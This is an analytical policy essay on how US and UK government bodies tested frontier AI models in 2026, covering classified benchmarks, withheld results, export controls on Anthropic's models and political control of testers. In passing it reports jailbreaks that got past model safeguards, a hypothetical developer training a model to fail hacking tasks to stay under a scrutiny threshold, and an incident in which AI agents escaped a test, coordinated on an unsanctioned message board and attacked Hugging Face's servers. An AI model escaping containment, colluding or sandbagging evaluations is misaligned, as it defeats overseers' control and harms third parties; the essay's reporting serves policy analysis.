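On 17 September the US centre called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Twelve days later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared it to Claude Mythos Preview and reported that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so outside checks are valuable. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes one such check by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an openly available model but trailed the leading models.

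In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) used both the centre's finding and Anthropic's in a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The foreword attributes Anthropic's comparison with Mythos Preview to "an American frontier AI developer". It also says that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. The evidence given is that GLM-5.3 matched a model announced five months earlier, but that lag is only one month shorter, and the US centre had already measured a gap of four months for GLM-5.2. The committee's claim that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars is better supported.

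The report also argues that Chinese models may differ from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. This is possible, since a well-hidden backdoor would pass most tests. But someone who accepts the argument will count a bad result against a Chinese model and give it no credit for a good one. An article in Just Security proposes a fairer rule, under which any model, American or foreign, would count as safe if it passed published standards. But the same article cites the American ban on Kaspersky's antivirus software as a precedent for restricting Chinese models, and officials imposed that ban because of Russian law, regardless of how well the software worked. A government that follows this precedent doesn't need test results to justify a ban, though they would make it look less arbitrary. Outsiders cannot fully judge how the House committees weighed their evidence, because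 the committees put some of it in a classified annex.

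## Classified tests and withheld results

Outsiders have to take the House committees' classified annex on trust. Since June 2026 the American government has asked for similar trust in its tests of American models. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because publishing test results can be dangerous.

### Reasons for secrecy

Publishing a detailed finding can help an attacker. If a tester publishes a prompt that gets a model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus, anyone can use the prompt. Computer security researchers who find a flaw conventionally tell the software's maker privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. This works less well for AI, because a developer may block one prompt and miss many similar ones, and nobody can fix the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

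Developers who know a test's questions can train a model on them, usually to raise its score. When a high score leads to extra scrutiny, they have a reason to lower it instead. Suppose officials want a closer look at any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. A developer in a hurry could take a model that solves 70, train it to fail 25 of those, and release it with nearly all its hacking skill intact.

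These arguments are a strong reason to keep test questions secret but a weak one for withholding much else that a tester knows. An exam board, for example, hides next summer's paper but publishes the syllabus, the pass mark and the results.

| Information | Harm from publishing it | Loss from withholding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test questions and simulated networks | Developers can train models on them | Outsiders cannot judge whether the test is any good |
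| Working attacks and jailbreaks | Criminals can copy them | Other developers may leave the same weakness open |
| The threshold for extra scrutiny | A developer can aim just below it | Nobody outside can tell whether officials apply it evenly |
| Overall scores | Attackers learn which model to use | The public gets no warning |
| Rules for who gets early access | Very little | Excluded companies cannot challenge the decision |

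### What secrecy costs

The US centre's DeepSeek evaluation is a good example of outside checking. The centre reported the rates behind its headline about party narratives, so readers outside government could see how much the fourfold figure depended on language, which they could not have worked out from the headline alone.

Publication also lets testers compare methods. The British and American results on GLM-5.2's hacking ability make each other more believable. Governments can exchange classified results, but most universities and companies cannot see them. People who need a warning, such as hospital network managers, usually have no security clearance either. The NCSC's December warning would have been much less persuasive without published results behind it.

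Developers and outside researchers can describe even a serious incident in detail fairly quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a court filing by a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, recounts what followed. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. The same day, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 agent transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and that some 700 had joined the attack. Within about six weeks of the incident, other developers could use these findings to check their own test environments.

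### Executive Order 14409, step by step

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his order on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. Its third section sets up a testing process, which agencies had 60 days to design. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), it works like this:

1. Three agencies write a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles signals intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.
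2. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run up to the model's release to the trusted partners, though some reports say they run up to its wider release. The order doesn't set how long those partners have the model before everyone else.

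The US centre plays only a small part in this. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process. But the NSA's director makes the resulting "determination", and the list of officials to consult about it includes neither Commerce nor NIST.

It is unclear what the director determines. The sentence on this follows one about the benchmark, the threshold and the sharing of results, and refers only to "such a determination". Grammatically, this is most likely the choice of threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to include the decision on each model, which makes practical sense because somebody has to make that decision. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, takes it to mean the decision about when to share results with developers and researchers. The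 director has a great deal of power under any of these readings.

The public order also leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the process could miss dangerous models if developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or 30 days is too short. It added that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target. The order came with no new money. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, doubts in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) that the agencies can do the work. The administration had cut the cybersecurity agency's staff by a third, and the Treasury knows about threats to banks but has little wider expertise in AI.

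### Whether the review is mandatory

The review is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order rules out using the testing provisions to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and then release a model over officials' objections. Some accounts make the review sound compulsory. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) describes the executive branch as "choosing which companies can release their products", a power the order does not give it.

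The confusion is understandable, because ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a different power to force a developer to withdraw two models. On 12 June the Commerce Department's export control bureau told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, and suspended public access worldwide. The bureau lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Protect Democracy, nobody had used that export control authority on an AI model before.

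After that, a developer might reasonably hesitate to refuse a voluntary request. The Brennan Center pointed out that companies know they could face legal and financial retaliation if they release a model without the government's approval. The subtitle of Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order a voluntary framework with "mandatory implications". That is about right, though the implications come from other laws and from fear of the administration.

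### A narrower kind of security

The classified benchmark measures only hacking. The US centre's remit, from a year earlier, also included biosecurity and chemical weapons, and Kyle's was wider still. So the American framing narrowed again in 2026, this time to a single area of security.

The gap may matter less for general-purpose models. A model that is very good at hacking will usually be good at biology too. Officials with access to it for 30 days could ask it about pathogens, though they would have no benchmark or threshold for that danger. The order would miss specialised biological tools, such as protein-design programs, because they can't break into networks. It would also miss a model with ordinary hacking ability and a strong tendency to deceive its operators.

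This focus is easier to explain by timing than to defend as a judgement about which dangers are worst. The administration wrote the order weeks after tests showed what Mythos Preview could do to a simulated company network. Cyber capability is also much easier to measure than biological uplift. Testers can see whether a model takes over the network, while measuring biological uplift can require volunteers to spend weeks in a laboratory.

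### The halt on publication

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the US centre to stop publishing assessments of AI models while the government implemented it. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the report, which relied on unnamed sources. The report named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave the instruction, so accounts that attribute the decision to him alone go too far. The centre was to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

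The Journal linked the halt to growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also described a dispute inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction and said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

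By 9 June 2026 the centre had published about five assessments of particular models: the two joint evaluations with the UK institute in 2024 and three reports on Chinese models. Critics of the halt often mention that the centre had carried out more than 40 evaluations, which The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) calls a "public track record". That figure must count all the evaluations the centre had completed, most of which it did not publish.

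Much of the secrecy about American models came before the halt. The Congressional Research Service notes that the centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing. The centre's director said in May that new collaborations with industry would help it expand its work "in the public interest", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That same month, the Commerce Department removed details of its testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, Transformer reported.

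### Reports on Chinese models continued

CAISI kept publishing reports on Chinese models after the halt. It released three in the next hundred days, as many as in the eight months before the halt. It finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal's story. Its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute also came out in July, and its findings on GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September.

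In November the Associated Press story carried by ABC News said that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". This is a fair description only of standalone assessments of American models, and the centre had published hardly any of those before.

Fear of helping attackers does not explain this pattern well. Someone who learns of a weakness in GLM-5.2 can download the model and exploit it indefinitely. If a closed American model had the same weakness, the developer could fix it or close the attacker's account. Based on that risk alone, officials had more reason to withhold the reports on Chinese models.

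There are more respectable explanations. American developers hand over unreleased models in confidence, and people considering installing a Chinese model benefit from a warning. The AI Action Plan had also told the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models. But the GLM-5.2 report included American models' scores in the same chart. Officials evidently did not consider all information about American capabilities too dangerous to publish, at least in a comparison where American models did better. We can tell from the dates that the halt was selective in its effect, but not whether Cairncross and his colleagues intended that.

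### The August framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the voluntary framework was complete. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that it would measure the hacking capabilities of the most advanced American models. The announcement came just after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

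The official did not explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report results. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The official told reporters that the document was unclassified, but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

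An article that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court says the framework "apparently excludes open weight models". If so, it leaves out the models for which pre-release testing is most valuable. A Chinese company would be very unlikely to lend the NSA an unreleased model, but American companies also release open-weight models.

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. It sought the procedural documents: the framework's text, the terms of participation, the identity of the trusted partners and the legal basis for the arrangement. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or the threshold. It argued that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, that companies left out of early access cannot know why, and that people working to prevent another Hugging Face incident cannot tell whether the government's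 tests cover that kind of behaviour.

The government replied on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the letter and the index that came with it:

| Records withheld | Pages | Main grounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, internal deliberation |
| A draft of the executive order, dated 24 May | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
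| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 | National security, the 2015 law, commercial confidentiality |

The government released none of the 60 pages, even in part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September to narrow the request, but the agreement evidently did not guarantee that any documents would be released.

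The national security claim is hard to reconcile with the White House official's statement to reporters in August that the framework was unclassified, because the exemption protects only properly classified information. The order requires the benchmark to be classified, but not the framework. Perhaps somebody classified the document later, or the official spoke imprecisely. A court could settle this by reviewing the document privately, but Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims.

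The index alone shows that messages about trusted partners began on 25 June, so the government was approving companies for early access five weeks before it finished the framework. It said it withheld the companies' names because they came from confidential customer lists. This suggests that developers proposed partners from among their own customers, which would be quick but would favour companies that already had a contract. There is a decent case for withholding the names, since a list of companies with an unreleased hacking tool would interest people trying to steal it, but that reason does not apply to the criteria for choosing the companies.

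### Budd's request

Budd wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He asked them to let the centre publish its research again "to the extent possible". He argued mainly on grounds of competition, saying that open findings help other American researchers build on the work and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

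The senator did not object to the classified benchmark. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the agency to work alongside the centre. His letter is harder for the administration to dismiss because he belongs to the president's own party and accepted the security framing, but still thought the halt was a mistake.

Budd's wording more or less concedes that security agencies, not senators, are in a position to judge how much can be published. But the centre published detailed scores for GLM-5.2 three weeks after his letter, so it would be odd if the right amount to publish about American models were nothing. That report met the part of his request that concerned Chinese models. It did much less for his argument about research in general, which depends on other testers being able to see how the centre evaluates the strongest models, which are American.

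Jake Taylor, whom Protect Democracy credits with establishing the US centre, went further in August and called for public, standardised testing tools. Developers could train against fully public tests, so his proposal would also need some private questions, which the centre's own tests already include.

### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy organisation, raised a different objection in October. It reads the order as having the NSA both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch a mistake.

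Such mistakes can be ordinary. Suppose the threshold is taking over a simulated network in at least half of ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 40% ought to fall short, but it would reach the threshold by luck about 37% of the time. With 40 attempts, that chance falls to about 13%. Ten attempts is realistic, since the UK institute gave Mythos Preview ten at The Last Ones. A competent outsider would spot the problem quickly, but an agency that wrote the test, ran it and classified the result might never hear about it.

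The Federation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are non-profit bodies that do long-term technical work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the government programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what a company does.

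The proposal answers the usual defence of secrecy, because these centres can check classified work without publishing it. The Federation responds to the objection about cost by saying that the centres already have secure buildings, suitable staff and defence contracts. It is less convincing on time, because the government gets at most 30 days with a model and a second assessor would need some of those days, unless it checked the benchmark in advance and looked only at borderline results afterwards.

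A more serious weakness is that the assessors would be independent of the AI companies but not of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and pays for much of their work. They would probably catch a badly designed test, but they seem less likely to resist a minister or general who wanted a particular answer. The public would still not see the tests or the results.

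### British practice

The UK institute shows that working with an intelligence agency does not require this much secrecy. The NCSC, part of Britain's counterpart to the NSA, was involved in the Zero Energy range, and the institute still published the models' success rates, times and costs, none of which would help anyone repeat the attack.

The arrangement also makes the American halt less effective, because the British government publishes measurements of how well the newest models from OpenAI, an American company, can hack. If publishing an overall score were dangerous, the halt would do little to prevent harm unless Britain joined it.

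The two testers have different jobs. A British score does not determine whether an American developer should offer its model to the NSA for 30 days, so developers have less reason to manipulate that score. The British institute also withholds some results, especially on biological and chemical weapons, and no law requires it to publish the rest. But it has published unwelcome findings about models from developers whose goodwill it needs, and an account of its own mistakes in the July 2026 incident.

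## Political control of the testers and their findings

An elected government is entitled to set its testers' priorities and replace their leaders. Testing becomes politicised when officials outside the testing body, for reasons unrelated to the evidence, decide who works there, what it tests, how it words its findings or how its results are used.

A minister who replaces a director for running sloppy tests is not politicising the work, because the reason bears on the evidence. The order to write "super intelligence" fully meets the definition of politicisation, since Trump chose the centre's wording and no test result suggested it. But it did the testing little harm, which shows that politicisation can be trivial. Officials rarely admit to a bad motive, so the practical checks are whether their stated reasons fit the facts and whether they treat similar cases alike.

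### Changes of director

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to direct the US centre. Accounts of what happened next differ. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that the department picked someone else, Chris Fall, while Burns was still onboarding. A department official said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. Transformer reported that the White House removed Burns four days into the job, partly out of antipathy to Anthropic.

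Neither account mentions any fault in Burns's work. The department did not cite a conflict of interest, and it knew where he had worked when it chose him. That concern would have been legitimate, because he had just left Anthropic and would have had to judge its models and those of its rivals. If Transformer is right, Burns's case is the clearest example of politicisation in the American record.

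Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, so he was more than a loyalist. He resigned on 20 July after three months. The department did not disclose why, and PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) relays a report that the post was always meant to be temporary. No public evidence links his resignation to the bitter dispute over Anthropic's models three weeks earlier. Arvind Raman has since been acting director while also running NIST, which leaves him less time to defend the centre's findings.

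The centre's testing agreements were deleted from the Commerce Department's website in May, which is harder to classify. Someone may have wanted to hide them, or the department may have announced them too early. The deletion shows poor transparency, but it is weak evidence of anything else because it is not known who made the decision or why.

### Reporting to the White House

In October 2026 Reuters relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the planned move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

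A formal transfer would at least create a record of who can give orders to whom. Under an informal transfer, staff have two sets of bosses, and Congress may struggle to find out which set made a particular decision.

The arrangement may also have started earlier than it seems. According to the same Reuters story, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre six months earlier, which would be around April, when Burns lost the job. If they accepted, the White House was already helping to run the centre when officials halted publication in June.

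Also in October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America's lead in AI, a promotional job much like the one Lutnick gave the centre.

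Critics quoted by the Associated Press fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The new reporting lines make this easier, but nobody has shown that officials have altered a finding.

### The restrictions on Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos had fewer and was for a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer networks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government and the UK institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

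Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower one. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes how the news reached the government almost by accident. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call with White House officials about something else, and they sent him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies.

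The next day, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the flaw or withdraw the models. Shortly after 5 p.m., Lutnick then sent a letter requiring government approval before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. Anthropic had taken both offline by 10 p.m.

The order did not formally bar American users, but the government treats giving a foreigner in the United States access to a controlled model as an export, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that the order could also affect a company whose internal software passed foreign employees' requests to the models. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telephoned Lutnick that evening when he realised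 that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. The export control thus served to withdraw the models from American users too. The official said Lutnick had acted at Trump's direction.

The letter cited national security without giving details. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but the government described its own evidence to the company only verbally. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* gives another possible reason. Herrera and Nolan cite Washington Post reporting that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations to get an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China.

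If that is right, the jailbreak cannot be the whole explanation. An order aimed at foreign nationals also fits a fear of Chinese access better than a fear of jailbreaks, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak just as well.

The evidence about the jailbreak itself was weak. Amazon's technique got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside cybersecurity experts made the same point in an open letter to the administration. Since a Chinese model could already do this work, an export ban could not keep the ability from China.

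Officials could answer that they were worried about the more dangerous Fable abilities the technique might have unlocked, not about those particular flaws. That worry was reasonable for a day or two, and more testing could settle it. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities.

On 26 June the Commerce Department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, but kept its restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, as well as computing power to test them. The controls ended on 30 June.

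Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable, according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. That wording suggests licensing, although an order Trump had signed four weeks earlier ruled out using its testing provisions to create a licence.

### The delay to GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. The reason was "Mythos-like" capability, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). About 20 partners were to get access at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving them "customer by customer" (Quartz, 2026). OpenAI complied but said publicly that this kind of process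 should not become the long-term default.

The US centre tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) also quotes a White House official who disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model two days later.

The official was right about the law, but the denial poorly describes what happened. Lutnick had told Altman in June that he wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model. OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose its two best products, so it would have had trouble treating this request as optional.

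| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government action | Export order covering all foreign nationals | Request for a limited release |
| Who acted | Lutnick, reportedly at Trump's direction | Cairncross's and Kratsios's offices |
| Main reason given | A jailbreak of Fable | "Mythos-like" capability |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Effect | Fable offline for almost three weeks | About two weeks with selected partners only |
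| US centre's part | Tested the models, then the revised safeguards | Tested the model before its wider release |

### How much the tests mattered

The centre's tests seem to have had little to do with the decision to restrict Fable. Transformer reported that the centre had apparently tested the model days before it went offline and that Fall had been briefed on its abilities. But the outcome depended on a contest for influence over Trump among people including Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and former White House AI adviser David Sacks. They were persuaded by evidence that a company provided by telephone.

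Testing had more influence on how the restrictions ended. The US official who spoke to Axios said that the centre and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate, which led to further fixes. Anthropic, however, says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Both accounts can be true if the old safeguards were strong overall but had one gap that officials wanted closed. The centre could clear this up by publishing its results, but officials have told it to stop doing so.

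The GPT-5.6 case looks better. Officials gave a reason that testing could check, the centre ran the tests before the wider release, and the delay was short. Quartz (2026) notes that the government's list of approved users still went further than the voluntary process in Trump's June order. Nobody outside government knows what test result would have held the model back.

### Whether the security framing was the cause

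The national-security framing made the Fable order easier by letting Lutnick act within a day and give no details. According to a Politico account relayed by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, a senior White House official called export controls "a last resort" after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. The order is close to a textbook case of securitisation, in which an official points to a grave threat to justify an exceptional measure.

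But Lutnick used export control law, not the centre's remit, so he could have sent the same letter if the centre had still been called the AI Safety Institute. The national-security framing also cannot explain why officials acted against Fable when GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws.

Hostility to Anthropic can explain some of that. The company had refused to allow the Pentagon unrestricted lawful use of its models, because it wanted to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using its models and labelled it a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American company. Sacks had called Anthropic "woke".

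If hostility to Anthropic was the cause, Anthropic should have been treated worse than OpenAI for similar capabilities, and it was. Anthropic got a legal order with a 90-minute deadline, while OpenAI got a request and daily technical meetings. Part of the difference has a fair explanation, because Fable was already public and it was too late to stagger its release. Hostility to Anthropic also does not explain why the government restricted OpenAI at all. It explains Burns's removal much better than it explains the whole policy on frontier models.

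Industry lobbying mostly favored looser restrictions. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access, while Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for terms friendlier to industry. Lobbying helps explain why the June order was voluntary and the restrictions were brief. Amazon set off the crackdown, but it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little reason to want the company's best models off the market.

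The lack of a statutory basis best explains the disorder. No law sets out who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, what evidence they need or how a developer can appeal, so much depended on which officials happened to be involved. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the export order had a very shaky legal basis, because the powers behind it were not designed for publicly available AI systems. Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, called the result "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

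A gap in the law lets officials act on bad motives, but it does not create those motives. The UK institute has no regulatory powers either, yet its record is quite different.

### The British comparison

The UK institute's personnel are at least as close to power as the American centre's. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025, and that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. If a security framing and close ties to intelligence agencies were enough to politicise a tester, the UK institute should show signs of being politicised.

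Britain has had no equivalent of Burns's removal or the American halt on publication. The UK institute's results also reach the people who can use them. OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that the institute found. They list none from the US centre, though it may have reported some privately.

Leung's two jobs give the prime minister an adviser who knows the test results, but they also put Leung in the slightly awkward position of having to tell the prime minister when a result embarrasses the government.

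Britain's dealings with Anthropic could produce such a result. In February 2025 the government announced the institute's new name and a partnership with the company, as Computer Weekly's *Government renames AI Safety Institute and teams up with Anthropic* reported. The agreement came from the government's new Sovereign AI unit, not the institute. Amodei hoped it would lead public agencies to use Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to improve their services. The government became a partner and possible customer of a company whose models it tests.

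The institute doesn't seem to have gone easy on Anthropic since then. Its report on the July 2026 incident attributed nearly all the misbehaviour to Anthropic's Mythos 5. But outsiders cannot tell whether the institute has toned down or withheld other findings.

British ministers have controlled what the institute studies, though. Kyle openly ruled out work on bias when little of it remained. This was milder than the American interventions, but he still narrowed a scientific body's research without citing evidence that bias had become less important.

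### The case for closeness

A tester can be independent and still be ignored. The US centre's tests of Fable hardly affected the decision to restrict it. When the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, it did not name the centre among the agencies involved, according to PYMNTS. Officials who work close to the president's advisers might at least get their results read. The Associated Press story also mentions the hope that this closeness will bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

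These are good reasons to include the centre's staff when officials decide what to do about a model, but weaker reasons to let White House officials manage the centre. Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to manage it about two months before the Fable order, and the centre was still peripheral to that decision. In Britain, the institute has routes into government through Leung and the NCSC, and there is no sign that it needs the prime minister's permission to publish.

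### Bills to put the centre into law

Two proposals in Congress would give the centre a legal basis. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsors the AI Security and Innovation Act. He and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Funding for the centre | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million |
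| Location | NIST, with a study of moving it | Commerce Department, outside NIST |
| New role | None yet, but the study would consider more powers | Licensing and overseeing private auditors of AI models |
| Status | House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026; no report of a floor vote since | Discussion draft, not introduced as of July 2026 |

These sums are authorisations, which set what Congress may spend; the money would still have to be appropriated separately. Even $20 million would be about a quarter of the UK institute's budget. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to provide $100 million a year, but withdrew it. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

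The larger draft faces more opposition because it would also override many state AI laws, and most Democrats oppose that provision in its present form. It would require frontier developers to have a licensed auditor, but not to follow the auditor's recommendations.

Transformer argues that putting the centre into law would help insulate it from political influence. A law that merely establishes the centre would make it harder to abolish, and a more secure future might attract better staff. But such a law would not have prevented the problems of 2026, because it would not have kept Burns in his job, made officials publish the centre's findings or stopped Lutnick's letter. To prevent those problems, Congress would have to limit the grounds for dismissing a director, require publication once a developer has had time to fix a flaw, and set a standard of evidence for restricting a model.

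Some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with testing. The move might reduce commercial pressure on the centre, but its new bosses would still answer to the president.

Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law. It has also begun drafting a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale considers how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily someone could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure, because weaker models could do the same work, but probably high on ease of use. Officials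 using such a scale would have had to explain why ease of use mattered more. But developers benefit from a scale on which few jailbreaks justify withdrawing a product, so the US centre would be a better body to write it.

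## Whether "safety" had become an unusable word

Obernolte's bill to put the US centre into law is titled the AI Security and Innovation Act, and it won a unanimous vote in committee. Defenders of the renaming might say that an "AI Safety Act" would have had no chance. Their defence combines the claims that the governments of 2025 would no longer accept the word "safety", that the public disliked it, and that dropping it protected the testers. The evidence for each of these claims is quite different.

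### What the word had come to suggest

"Safety" began to disappear from official titles before Trump returned to office. Sunak held the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025. At first only the title changed, as the governments at Seoul still issued a statement on "AI safety science".

In his *Remarks* (2025) to the Paris summit on 11 February, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, which had been the conference's title "a couple of years ago". The Spectator introduced its transcript of the speech, *Read*, with the best-known line: "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety".

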